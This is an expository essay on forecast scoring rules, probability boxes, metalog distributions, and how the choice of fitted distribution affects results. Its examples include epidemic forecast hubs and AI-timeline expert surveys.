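One intuitive rule scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the range within 1 millibar of the outcome. Under this rule the best factor was 0.02, which made already overconfident forecasts nearly certain. The rule is improper because a forecaster scores best by putting all the probability on the most likely small range. The four proper rules in the comparison widened the forecasts, with factors between 1.62 and 2.41.

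The same data show why a forecaster might prefer to state quantiles separately. The 50% intervals had the right coverage at a factor of 1.78, but the 90% intervals needed a factor of 2.11, so no single factor could make the normal curve right at both levels. With separate quantiles, the forecaster could have corrected each interval by its own amount.

### The Winkler interval score

The statistician Robert Winkler proposed the usual score for a single interval in 1972. For an equal-tailed interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, the score is its width plus a penalty for any miss:

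(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l,
(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u,

and just u − l if the outcome y falls inside. In the running example α is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the interval costs 20. If the outcome is 50, the score is 100 − 10 = 90. If it is 120, the score is 90 + 20 × 20 = 490.

A penalty of 20 per unit makes the score proper for a 90% interval. Lowering the upper end by one unit reduces the width by 1 but adds 20 to the penalty whenever the outcome is above the interval. This improves the expected score only if the chance of such an outcome is below 1 in 20, or 5%. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the 5% and 95% quantiles.

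The score equals the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends, multiplied by 2/α. For an outcome of 120, the pinball loss is 0.05 × 110 = 5.5 for the lower end and 0.95 × 20 = 19 for the upper end. Their sum is 24.5, and multiplying by 2/α = 20 gives 490 again.

### The weighted interval score

Most forecasting projects collect more than one interval. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score, which combines a median m with K equal-tailed intervals. If the intervals have nominal levels 1 − α₁, 1 − α₂ and so on, and Winkler scores IS₁, IS₂ and so on, it is

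[½|y − m| + (α₁/2)IS₁ + … + (α_K/2)IS_K] / (K + ½).

Suppose the forecaster in the running example adds a median of 40 and a 50% interval of 25 to 60. For this interval α is 0.5, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside it adds a penalty of 4.

| Part of the score | Outcome 50 | Outcome 120 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ × distance from the median | 5 | 40 |
| ¼ × score of the 50% interval | 8.75 | 68.75 |
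| 1/20 × score of the 90% interval | 4.5 | 24.5 |
| Total, divided by 2.5 | 7.3 | 53.3 |

The score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. If a forecast gives only a median, its score is the distance between the median and the outcome, so a project can compare point forecasts and interval forecasts on one scale. Analysts can also split the score into interval width, penalties for forecasting too high and penalties for forecasting too low, which shows whether a team scored poorly because its intervals were wide or because they missed the outcome.

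The COVID-19 Forecast Hub scores its teams this way. Its 23 quantiles are a median and the ends of 11 intervals, with nominal levels of 10% to 90% in steps of 10, plus 95% and 98%. CDC now coordinates the Hub and combines the submissions by taking their median, according to the agency's *Behind the Model*. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the weighted interval score the "de facto standard" in epidemic forecasting.

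The score is in the units of the quantity being forecast, so large states and bad weeks dominate the averages. Bracher and colleagues defend this, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 people die should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 die. Anyone who disagrees can take logs of the quantiles and outcomes before scoring them, if none of them is zero. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the pinball loss stays proper under any such increasing transformation. Teams wouldn't have to submit anything new, although their ranking could change.

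### Can anyone compare intervals fairly?

Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) argue in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* that forecasters should abandon intervals for full densities because there is no sound way to compare intervals. They imagine a researcher who has two long series of 90% intervals and the outcomes, and who knows that both forecasters were aiming for 90% coverage but not which quantiles they used.

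If both series have exactly the right coverage and their misses are independent over time, the usual advice is to prefer the shorter intervals. Real intervals seldom have exactly the right coverage, so the researcher has to decide how much extra width a gain in coverage is worth. Askanazi and colleagues want a score whose expected value is best for the shortest interval with the correct coverage, and which the researcher can compute without knowing the true distribution or the forecasters' quantiles.

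An obvious scoring rule, which awards one point for each hit and deducts a fixed amount per unit of width, can favor a useless forecast over a correct one. In the running example, with a deduction of 0.02, a forecaster who states a correct 90% interval of 10 to 100 can expect 0.9 − 90 × 0.02 = −0.9 points. A forecaster who always states an interval of zero width almost never hits a continuous quantity, but loses nothing for width and gets about 0. Statisticians call this Casella's paradox. A smaller deduction avoids it here, but the paradox still occurs for any quantity that is uncertain enough. Some more elaborate formulas avoid it, but the deduction that makes a 90% interval optimal still depends on the true distribution, which the researcher doesn't know.

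The Winkler score fails their test for a different reason. Askanazi and colleagues consider a quantity between 0 and 1 whose density is highest at zero and falls steadily. A forecaster who correctly reports its shortest 75% interval, from 0 to 0.13, has an expected Winkler score of 0.29. A competitor who aims for the equal-tailed interval but misplaces both ends has a better expected score, 0.26, even though the competitor's interval is wider (0.19) and covers only 70% of outcomes.

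Askanazi and colleagues explain that the forecaster gave the shortest interval, but the researcher used the Winkler score, which is designed for equal-tailed intervals. They accept that the score works when everyone knows which quantiles should be the endpoints. Their objection therefore applies to projects that ask for "a 90% interval" without saying which one, and is much narrower than their recommendation to abandon intervals. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub avoids the problem by specifying the quantiles.

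The shortest interval may also be the wrong target. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a process that is much more predictable at some times than at others, and compared three kinds of 95% interval. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The narrowest kind had an average width of 3.79, against 4.00 for intervals based on the true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles at each moment, but its average Winkler score was worse, at 10.64 against 9.55. Its intervals were narrow on average because they shrank to a single point when the next value was hardest to predict, which is when a user most needs a range. Askanazi and colleagues' requirement that misses be independent over time might exclude some intervals of this kind, but a comparison of average width and coverage would not.

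### Elicitability

Askanazi and colleagues left open whether a suitable score for the shortest interval might exist. Brehmer and Gneiting answered this by asking which kinds of interval are *elicitable*. A feature of a distribution is elicitable if a single scoring function, for every distribution in the class under consideration, has its lowest expected value only when the forecaster reports that feature correctly. The mean is elicitable because it minimises expected squared error, and the median because it minimises expected absolute error. The variance is not elicitable on its own.

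An equal-tailed interval is a pair of quantiles. Each quantile has its own pinball loss, so the sum of the two losses is a suitable score for the interval, which is therefore elicitable. Many other scores also work, such as the sum of the two losses on a transformed scale. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, apart from changes that make no difference to comparisons, only the Winkler score meets two natural requirements: the score must stay the same when the same amount is added to the forecast and the outcome, and when the signs of both are reversed. For quantities that take only whole numbers, several equal-tailed intervals can be correct at once and share the same expected score.

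The shortest interval is not elicitable for broad classes of distributions. An example from Frongillo and Kash shows why. Suppose there are two possible distributions, A and B.

- **A** spreads 90% of its probability evenly from 0 to 1 and the other 10% evenly from 2 to 5. Its shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1.
- **B** spreads 90% evenly from 0 to 2 and the other 10% evenly from 2 to 5. Its shortest 90% interval is 0 to 2.

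A mixture of the two gives B a weight of w and A a weight of 1 − w. For any w above zero, some of the 90% lies between 1 and 2, so the interval from 0 to 1 holds less than 90% of the probability. The shortest 90% interval is then 0 to 2, even if w is tiny.

Suppose a suitable scoring function existed. Let D be the expected score of 0 to 1 minus the expected score of 0 to 2. D must be negative under A, where 0 to 1 is correct, and positive under B, where 0 to 2 is correct. The expected score under a mixture is the weighted average of those under A and B, so D rises linearly from negative to positive as w goes from 0 to 1. At some w in between, D is zero and the two intervals have the same expected score, although only 0 to 2 is correct. This contradicts the assumption that every incorrect report scores worse, so no such scoring function can exist.

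The full theorem covers more realistic distributions than these blocks, but they must still have gaps where the density is zero. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether the shortest interval is elicitable for classes of distributions with positive density everywhere, such as mixtures of normal distributions. For a symmetric distribution with one peak, the shortest and equal-tailed intervals are the same.

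Brehmer and Gneiting confirm the technical problem with shortest intervals but reject the conclusion that intervals can't be compared. Asking for equal-tailed intervals avoids the problem. Both sides agree that full distributions contain more information, and Brehmer and Gneiting call them the gold standard. Askanazi and colleagues add that densities are easy to compute by simulation, which is a good argument when a statistical model produces the forecast but a much weaker one when a person has judged only two numbers.

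### What an interval score can't see

Suppose one forecaster believes in the normal curve that fits the running example and another believes in the lognormal. Both state the interval 10 to 100, and the outcome is 200. Both get a Winkler score of 90 + 20 × 100 = 2,090, although they gave very different probabilities to a value as high as 200.

The logarithmic score distinguishes the two forecasts. It is the natural logarithm of the density that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, ln f(y), and higher is better. For an outcome of 200, it is about −18.3 for the normal and −9.3 for the lognormal, which gave that outcome about 7,600 times the density. The score is strictly proper, but one bad miss can dominate an average, and a forecast that gave the outcome zero density scores minus infinity. To limit this, the US influenza contest set a floor of −10 on scores, but Bracher and colleagues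 point out that the floor made the score improper.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also needs a full distribution, but takes distance into account. It compares the forecaster's CDF with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx,

where 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error. It is also twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, which is why the weighted interval score approximates it when there are many evenly spaced intervals.

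For the outcome of 200, the CRPS reverses the ranking. It is about 130 for the normal and 145 for the lognormal, so the normal does better. Most of the normal's probability is closer to 200, since its median is 55 and the lognormal's is 32. The logarithmic score is unaffected by this because it depends only on the density at the outcome.

Bracher and colleagues give a similar example with hospital beds. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and 190 patients arrive. F has the better logarithmic score, −9.37 against −9.69, because its tail is slightly heavier. G has the better weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3 (figures from the *Correction*, 2022). A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under F and 128 under G. Both are far too few, but G would have helped more. For an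 epidemic that is hard to predict, they prefer scores that take distance into account, though they accept that the logarithmic score may be more appropriate where a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

The scores differ mostly in how they rate a forecast's tails. When Bracher and colleagues applied several of them to 26 influenza models from the 2016/17 season, the same three models ranked highest on every score. But two models whose forecasts had fairly accurate centres but tails that were too light did well on the interval scores and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score. Anyone using only interval scores could have missed the problem.

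A project also cannot compute the logarithmic score afterwards from the quantiles it collected. An analyst could fill in the density between the quantiles in some reasonable way, but would have to invent the tails beyond the outermost ones. With weekly forecasts for 50 states, about one outcome a week falls outside even perfectly calibrated 98% intervals, and these outcomes affect an average logarithmic score the most.

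Asking for more extreme quantiles helps to some extent. In the running example, the 99% quantile is 119 for the normal and 161 for the lognormal. With an outcome of 200, the pinball losses at that level are 80.5 and 38.5, so the lognormal now scores better because of its heavier tail. But Bracher and colleagues suspect that forecasters may be uncomfortable stating quantiles further out than the Hub's, and past data provide little guidance there. Only about one outcome in a hundred exceeds a correct 99% quantile, so someone forecasting a single series weekly would wait about two years, on average, for each one.

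## The case for bounds and flexible curves instead of a named family

Quantiles alone don't determine an average, and if a forecaster fits a lognormal to them to get one, the result depends partly on that choice. To calculate with probabilities without choosing a named family, a forecaster can either find the lowest and highest answers among all the distributions that match the stated quantiles, or draw a single flexible curve through them.

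### Building a p-box

A probability box (p-box) with lower bound L and upper bound U represents every CDF F for which

L(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ U(x) at every x.

Suppose the forecaster in the running example adds that the quantity cannot exceed 500. The CDF then equals 0.05 at 10, 0.95 at 100 and 1 at 500. Because a CDF never decreases, these points also bound its values everywhere else.

| Value of x | Lowest possible F(x) | Highest possible F(x) |
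|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Between 10 and 100 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Between 100 and 500 | 0.95 | 1 |

The chance of exceeding 50 is 1 − F(50), so it lies between 5% and 95%. The chance of exceeding 200 lies between 0 and 5%.

To find the lowest possible mean, put each block of probability as low as it can go. That means 5% at 0, 90% just above 10, and 5% just above 100:

0.05 × 0 + 0.90 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.

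For the highest possible mean, put each block as high as it can go:

0.05 × 10 + 0.90 × 100 + 0.05 × 500 = 115.5.

The ceiling contributes 25 to the higher figure. A ceiling of 1,000 would raise that figure to 140.5, and without a ceiling the mean would have no upper limit.

A p-box puts bounds on the CDF instead of on the mean and variance. Ferson and Kreinovich, in *Representation, Elicitation, and Aggregation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis*, defend this on the grounds that decisions about risk often depend on a threshold, such as a legal limit on a pollutant, and the CDF gives the probability of staying below it. They also point out that familiar descriptions of uncertainty are special cases. A p-box is an ordinary distribution when its lower and upper bounds are the same curve, and a rectangle when the forecaster knows only a minimum and a maximum.

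### Making the box narrower

Anything else the forecaster knows can rule out some of the distributions. The table shows the effect of adding several pieces of information to the running example, each on its own.

| Added knowledge | Mean | Chance of exceeding 50 | Chance of exceeding 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 to 115.5 | 5% to 95% | 0 to 5% |
| The mean is 40 | 40 | 5% to 70% | 0 to 5% |
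| The density has a single peak | 19 to 85 | 6% to 75% | 0 to 3.75% |
| The median is 40 | 27.5 to 88.5 | 5% to 50% | 0 to 5% |
| The median is 40 and the quartiles are 25 and 60 | 35 to 75.5 | 25% to 50% | 0 to 5% |

A known mean helps because a high chance of exceeding 50 pulls the mean up. Call that chance p. To keep the mean as low as possible for a given p, put 5% of the probability at 0, 0.95 − p just above 10, p − 0.05 just above 50, and 5% just above 100. The mean is then

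10(0.95 − p) + 50(p − 0.05) + 100 × 0.05 = 12 + 40p,

which is 40 when p is 70%. Any higher chance would require a mean above 40.

If the distribution has a single peak, the density cannot rise past that peak, so the top 5% can't be concentrated near 500. That 5% lies as far out as possible when it is spread evenly from 100 to 500, which puts three-quarters of it above 200.

Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, derive bounds for several common combinations of knowledge. If a forecaster knows only the minimum, the maximum and the mean, the chance of exceeding a value x above the mean is at most (mean − minimum)/(x − minimum). For a mean of 40 and a minimum of 0, the chance of exceeding 50 is at most 80%. The overlap between this box and the original one gives a range of 5% to 80%, which is valid but wider than the 5% to 70% found by using all the knowledge at once.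 Ferson and colleagues warn that taking the overlap of boxes can miss such interactions.

A p-box can also lose information. Ferson and Kreinovich describe a quantity that comes from one of two equally likely sources, one giving values between 0 and 3 and the other giving values between 1 and 2. The quantity has at least a 50% chance of being between 1 and 2, but its p-box also contains a distribution that is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5 and is never between 1 and 2. They therefore suggest keeping the original information as well as the p-box.

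### The argument against assumed shapes

In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts estimate the probability of harm by combining uncertain inputs, such as the concentration of a pollutant and the amount people eat. They often have little data on an input, so they choose a default shape for its distribution, such as a triangle, or apply the maximum-entropy rule. Ferson and colleagues say that using such defaults has "more in common with wishful thinking than it does with scientific deduction".

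They argue that an assessment's results, especially the probabilities of extremes, can depend heavily on input distributions whose shapes nobody has evidence for. An analyst could test other shapes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten inputs with five candidate shapes each give nearly ten million combinations.

They also argue that the calculation doesn't need these assumptions. Analysts can add, multiply and otherwise combine p-boxes, even without knowing how the quantities depend on one another. If the model is right and each input's box contains its true distribution, the resulting box contains the true distribution of the answer.

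To demonstrate this, they added four independent quantities and assumed they knew different amounts about each. The first was lognormal, with parameters known only within ranges. The second had a known minimum, maximum and peak. For the third they had six measurements between 0 and 1, and the fourth was uniform. The mean of the total had to lie between 1.4 and 2.3, and extreme totals could be much more probable than they were in a calculation with maximum-entropy inputs. The analyst can't rule out these higher probabilities, though the bounds don't show that they are correct.

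Supporters of maximum entropy can reply that they claim only to give the best description of someone's ignorance, not to describe how the quantity really varies. Ferson and colleagues accept that the maximum entropy distribution may be the best *single* distribution for this, but they see no need to choose just one. A uniform distribution assigns equal probability to all values, whereas the analyst knows only that the probabilities are unknown.

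This argument is mathematically right, since an analyst can complete the calculation without assuming any distribution shapes. But the result is a range of probabilities, and someone still has to act on it.

### When the bounds are too wide to use

In the earlier demand example, with units that cost $3 and sell for $12, the lognormal led to an order of 51 units. The p-box, with its ceiling of 500, instead gives the buyer a range of expected profits for each possible order.

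| Order | Lowest expected profit | Highest expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | $84 | $90 |
| 51 units | −$14 | $434 |
| 100 units | −$132 | $846 |

The ranges overlap, so the p-box doesn't determine which order is best. It also doesn't show which of the distributions inside it are more likely. Ferson and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a specific answer may be the main drawback of their approach.

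Decision theorists have proposed rules for such cases. Under the maximin rule, the buyer picks the order with the best worst case, which here is 10 units. Under the maximax rule, the buyer considers only the best case and orders 100. The Hurwicz rule gives the best case a weight γ and the worst case a weight 1 − γ, so the buyer orders 10 units if γ is below 2/9 and 100 if it is above. The buyer could instead minimise regret, the most that an order could fall short of the best order for the true distribution, by ordering 80 units. The shortfall is then at most $168.

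These rules give the buyer an answer, but the answer depends heavily on the rule. A critic could say that this replaces an arbitrary choice of family with an arbitrary choice of rule. I think it is still an improvement when the buyer chooses the rule, because the rule then reflects how much risk the buyer will accept and attributes no extra beliefs to the forecaster. A rule is less attractive when the forecaster has beliefs about the middle of the distribution and hasn't been asked for them.

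Ferson (2007), in *Rough but ready tools for calculations under variability and uncertainty*, argues that anyone who thinks the bounds are too wide should add the missing information, and that if there isn't any, a narrower answer would mislead readers. Ferson describes ordinary probability theory as prone to "lying", or claiming more than the analyst knows, and plain intervals as prone to "cowardice", or claiming less.

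Wide bounds can still be enough for a decision. Ferson gives the example of hunters in Massachusetts and Connecticut who eat waterfowl contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The hazard quotient is a hunter's dose divided by the dose considered tolerable. Its mean lay between 3.8 and 31, so the average dose was well above the tolerable level whichever distribution was right. But the median lay between 0.6 and 55, so the bounds didn't show whether most hunters were above that level.

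When the bounds don't settle a decision, an analyst can use them to choose what to find out next. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, describe "pinching", which means making one input more precise to see how much the uncertainty in the result shrinks. One of their measures of uncertainty is the area between the two bounds. In the running example this area is 101.5, the same as the gap between the lowest and highest means. Learning that the median is 40 would cut it by 40%, to 61, while lowering the ceiling from 500 to 200 would cut it by only 15%. Someone who needs the mean should therefore ask about the median first, but the median gives no information about values above 200, so anyone worried about those should ask about the ceiling.

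The defense that wide bounds reflect real ignorance is strongest for an input that hardly anyone has studied. A forecaster who gives only the bounds 10 and 100 usually knows more than that. Few would accept that 90% of the probability could lie just above 10, but the p-box includes that possibility until someone asks the forecaster about it and uses the answer to tighten the p-box.

### How people use p-boxes

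Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, tested how people make decisions from p-boxes. They asked participants to imagine working for the Red Cross in Peru and deciding each night whether to send blankets to alpacas. Blankets cost $1,000, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $5,000. Given a single probability of freezing, the best policy is to send blankets when that probability is at least 20%, because at 20% the expected cost of not sending them (0.2 × $5,000) equals the $1,000 cost of the blankets.

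Participants first made 18 decisions from single forecasts, drawn as CDFs, with feedback and bonuses. They then made 12 decisions based on several forecasts. One group saw an ensemble of seven evenly spaced CDFs, and the other saw a p-box with the same outer edges. The researchers gave no feedback on these 12 decisions because scoring them would have meant declaring one decision rule correct.

The results were reported as a Hurwicz weight, where 0 means that people used only the coldest forecast and 1 means that they used only the warmest. Among the 156 participants in the first experiment, the average weight was 0.23 for p-boxes and 0.26 for ensembles. The 95% credible interval for the difference ran from −0.12 to 0.07. If the forecasts put the chance of freezing between 10% and 50%, a weight of 0.23 means acting as though it were

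0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 50% = 41%.

Both groups were therefore cautious about disagreement between forecasts, but neither followed the maximin rule strictly. They described their methods differently, however. In the p-box group, 32 people said they relied mainly on the coldest edge and 13 on a middle value. In the ensemble group, 20 said they relied mainly on the coldest forecast, 23 on the median or average, and 10 on the majority.

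The second experiment, with 142 participants, used ensembles of 20 forecasts, with 19 close together and one far away. The weight was 0.14 when the cluster was at the cold end and 0.64 when it was at the warm end. About 39% of the warm-end group had weights above 0.8, which suggests that they largely ignored the single cold forecast. A p-box would have looked the same in both cases, because it shows only the outer edges. A third experiment, with 99 participants, tested whether calling the forecasters "equally reliable" instead of "reliable" had affected the first experiment, and found almost no difference.

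A p-box hides the cluster of forecasts, and whether that is an advantage depends on why the forecasts agree. If 19 agencies have independent evidence, their agreement is informative and the p-box discards it. If they all use the same weather model, people may give the cluster too much weight, and the p-box prevents this.

Participants also took too much risk with both displays. In the first experiment, they typically sent blankets only once the chance of freezing reached 31%, instead of 20%. One participant described sending them at about 40% as the "most conservative and safe choice". So people can be cautious about which forecast to believe and still take too much risk once they have settled on a probability.

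The experiments used a simple yes/no decision and p-boxes that summarised several complete forecasts. They didn't test whether people would respond the same way to a much wider box built from one forecaster's two quantiles.

### Interpolating between the stated points

A forecaster who needs a single answer can draw one curve through the stated points instead of keeping every curve that fits. The simplest method is linear interpolation, which joins neighbouring points on the CDF with straight lines. This spreads probability evenly between neighbouring points and gives the same distribution as maximum entropy did. With points at 0, 10, 100 and 500, the running example has a mean of about 65, a 55% chance of exceeding 50 and a 3.75% chance of exceeding 200.

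Adding a median of 40 and quartiles of 25 and 60 changes the mean to about 55 and the chance of exceeding 50 to 37.5%. The new estimate of that chance is more trustworthy than the earlier 55%, because the p-box with the same quantiles limits it to between 25% and 50%. Stating more points makes the result depend less on the interpolation.

The chance of exceeding 200 is still 3.75%, because the new points are all below 100. That figure comes entirely from the straight line between 100 and 500. Drawing the line on a logarithmic scale would give 2.8%. Smoother methods fit a curve to each segment and avoid abrupt changes in density, but the analyst must make sure the CDF never falls. These methods still need a rule for what happens beyond the outermost quantiles.

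### Metalog distributions

A quantile-parameterised distribution uses the stated quantiles to set the coefficients of a formula for the whole curve. The best-known example is the metalog, introduced by Keelin (2016), in *The Metalog Distributions*. Its formula gives the quantile Q at each probability p:

Q(p) = a₁ + a₂ ln(p/(1 − p)) + a₃(p − 0.5) ln(p/(1 − p)) + a₄(p − 0.5) + …

With only two terms, this is the symmetric logistic distribution that Metaculus uses by default. The third term makes it lopsided, and the fourth changes the weight of the tails relative to the middle. Later terms use higher powers of p − 0.5 and allow more complicated shapes, including several peaks.

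The formula is linear in its coefficients, so three quantiles give three linear equations for a three-term metalog. When there are more quantiles than terms, the usual method is least squares, as SAS's *What is the metalog distribution?* (2023) explains. A metalog is still a distribution family, but it can include more terms when the forecaster states more quantiles.

Keelin also provides versions with a lower limit, an upper limit or both. For a quantity that can't be negative, the formula describes ln(Q) instead of Q. Suppose the forecaster states a median of 40 as well as the interval of 10 to 100. Since ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, the equations are

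ln 40 = a₁,
ln 100 = a₁ + 2.944a₂ + 1.325a₃,
ln 10 = a₁ − 2.944a₂ + 1.325a₃.

Subtracting the last equation from the second gives a₂ = 0.391, and adding them gives a₃ = −0.177. The curve passes exactly through all three points.

Matching the points doesn't settle the tails. All three versions below have the same 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

| Three-term metalog | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|
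| No limits | 136 | 185 |
| Lower limit of 0 | 162 | 323 |
| Limits of 0 and 500 | 153 | 248 |

The version without limits also has a 1% quantile of about −5, which is impossible for this quantity. The version with only a lower limit has a power-law upper tail, in which doubling a very high value cuts the chance of exceeding it by a factor of about ten. The forecaster never specified that rate. Khokhlov (2021), in *Conditional Value at Risk and Partial Moments for the Metalog Distributions*, derives an exact formula for conditional value at risk, the average outcome beyond a chosen quantile. The formula makes the calculation easy, but for an extreme quantile the result still depends on the shape of the tail, which nobody has assessed.

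### When a metalog fit fails

A valid quantile function must rise as p rises, and the metalog equations don't guarantee this. Suppose the forecaster's median is 20 instead of 40, with the same interval of 10 to 100. An unbounded three-term metalog matches all three numbers, but its 15% quantile is 9.5, below its 5% quantile of 10. For this interval, the fit is valid only if the median is between about 21 and 89.

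The forecaster's numbers are sound, and the version with a lower limit of 0 fits them. Other failures occur in the tails. *Keelin (MetaLog) distribution/Ttail constraints*, from the documentation for the modelling program Analytica, reports that ordinary least squares commonly produces tails that turn back on themselves, so the program requires the tails to run in the right direction when it fits the curve. *The QFlex Distribution* proposes a different formula, built from valid quantile functions, that keeps rising as long as its coefficients meet simple conditions.

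*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public. The survey team had planned to fit gamma distributions to the forecasts, as earlier studies had, but a gamma generally couldn't match all three points that a respondent gave. Instead, the team tried a metalog first and, if it failed their checks, moved on to other flexible curves, including a mixture of three skew-normals. These curves were closer to what respondents had said, but respondents whose answers differed only slightly could get curves from different families, and so with different tails.

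## How much the choice of family changes the answer

A normal curve and a lognormal curve can both match the running example's 90% interval of 10 to 100 exactly but differ in almost every other way.

In the normal fit, each end of the interval lies 1.645 standard deviations from the mean, so

μ = (10 + 100)/2 = 55 and σ = (100 − 10)/(2 × 1.645) = 27.4.

A normal curve is symmetric, so 55 is also the median. For the lognormal, the same calculation on logarithms gives

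μ = (ln 10 + ln 100)/2 = 3.454 and σ = (ln 100 − ln 10)/(2 × 1.645) = 0.700.

The median is then e^3.454 = 31.6. The mean is higher, at e^(3.454 + 0.700²/2) = 40.4, because of the long upper tail.

The chance of exceeding a value depends on how many standard deviations the value lies from the mean. On the normal curve, 50 is 0.18 standard deviations below the mean and 200 is 5.3 above it. For the lognormal, ln 50 is 0.65 standard deviations above the mean of the logarithm and ln 200 is 2.63 above it. The table also includes the gamma curve that fits the interval, which has shape 2.44 and scale 18.4.

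| Family | Median | Mean | Chance of exceeding 50 | Chance of exceeding 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55 | 55 | 57% | 6 in 100 million |
| Gamma | 39 | 45 | 35% | 0.05% |
| Lognormal | 31.6 | 40.4 | 26% | 0.4% |

A value above 200 is about 70,000 times as likely under the lognormal as under the normal. The two families also disagree about the middle, because the forecaster stated only the two ends. The gap in cumulative probability is widest near 41, where the chance of a value at or below 41 is 30% under the normal and 64% under the lognormal. Above 100, the cumulative probabilities can't differ by more than 5 percentage points, because the forecaster left only 5% of the probability there.

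How much the choice of family matters depends on the decision. The buyer who wanted the 75% quantile of demand would order 73 units under the normal and 51 under the lognormal. If demand is really lognormal, ordering 73 lowers the expected profit by about $20, or 9%, a fairly small loss for such a different order. But an insurer who used the normal to price a policy that pays out only when demand exceeds 200 would get the price badly wrong.

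A forecaster who also stated a median of 40 would have noticed a problem, because none of the three curves has that median. Stating the median would constrain the tails much less, since the tails differed even among metalogs that matched the same three quantiles.

The choice of family matters less when the interval is narrower. If the forecaster had stated 90 to 100 instead of 10 to 100, the normal and lognormal medians would have been 95 and 94.9, and the chances of exceeding 97 would have been 26% and 24%. The logarithm is almost a straight line over such a narrow range, so the two curves have nearly the same shape.

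### Three answers and a two-parameter curve

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, AI researchers forecast when machines would reach various milestones. Half of them gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave probabilities for three set dates. The survey team fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) uses the 2023 answers to examine how much these steps affected the results.

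A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. The survey gave no justification for choosing it, and the respondents entered only numbers and never saw the fitted curves. Adamczewski accepts that a strong theory about a quantity could justify overriding what people said about it, but knows of no such theory here.

One respondent gave a 90% chance that a milestone would arrive within 150 years. The fitted gamma distribution raised that chance to 99.98%, leaving almost no chance of a longer wait. Adamczewski calculates that the odds of arrival within 150 years rose 777-fold.

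Much of the problem comes from the loss function, the formula that measures how badly a curve misses the stated points. The survey's fits minimise the squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities, as SHELF does. Moving 90% to 99.98% adds 0.0998², or about 0.01, to the loss, the same as moving 50% to 60%. A curve that matches two answers perfectly and misses the third by ten percentage points therefore has a lower total loss (0.0100) than one that misses all three by six points (0.0108). In the worst fits, either the 10% answer or the 90% answer had effectively no influence on the gamma curve.

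Adamczewski prefers the log loss. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, it is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

This loss is smallest when q equals p, and for any p between 0 and 1 it grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. Changing a probability from 90% to 99.98% adds 0.53 to the smallest possible loss, while changing it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.02, so the first error now counts about 26 times as much as the second. With the log loss, the outer answers now affected the gamma fit, although it still couldn't match all three answers. By an informal estimate, the squared-error fits were extremely poor for more than 15% of the data, but most were close to the log-loss fits.

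Yet the average curve hardly changed when Adamczewski used a different loss function, or when he replaced the gamma with a Weibull (another two-parameter family for positive quantities), a generalised gamma, or flexible curves that interpolate between the stated points. The flexible curves are his own proprietary product, so he had no obvious motive to find that they made little difference.

Both results can hold because the survey's combined forecast is an average of the individual probabilities. An error of 10 percentage points in one curve out of 1,000 moves the average by 0.01 points. Even if 15% of the curves were 10 points too high at the same date, the average would be only 1.5 points too high, and errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. Most of the curves also missed the experts' answers by far less than the experts differed from one another. The middle half of the experts'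 probabilities for the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski suggests that most of the fits were good enough, but admits to not fully understanding why the effect was so small, since some of the errors were clearly biased in one direction.

The family could have mattered a great deal if the forecasts had been combined another way. Suppose two people say 50% and 90%, and a poor fit turns the 90% into 99.98%. Their average rises from 70% to 75%. The geometric mean of the odds, which some statisticians recommend because it gives more weight to extreme forecasts, rises from 75% to 99%. Adamczewski couldn't use that method on the survey because, for nearly every year, many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1.

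The wording of the question changed the answer far more than any change of family did. In the published results for 2023, machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, a difference of 69 years between two nearly equivalent questions.

The individual curves are still not safe to use. Suppose the milestone had not arrived after 150 years, and consider the respondent who gave a 90% chance that it would. The respondent's own forecast would get a logarithmic score of ln 0.10 = −2.3, while the curve fitted to that respondent's answers would score −8.5.

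### Bounds on consumers' inflation forecasts

Economists often need a single figure for each person's expected inflation, for example to study whether people who expect more inflation spend more. In the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations, each respondent divides 100% probability among ten ranges for inflation over the next 12 months, from a fall in prices of 12% or more to a rise of 12% or more. Analysts commonly fit a generalised beta distribution, which is a beta curve moved and stretched to cover a chosen range, to each person's answers and report its mean.

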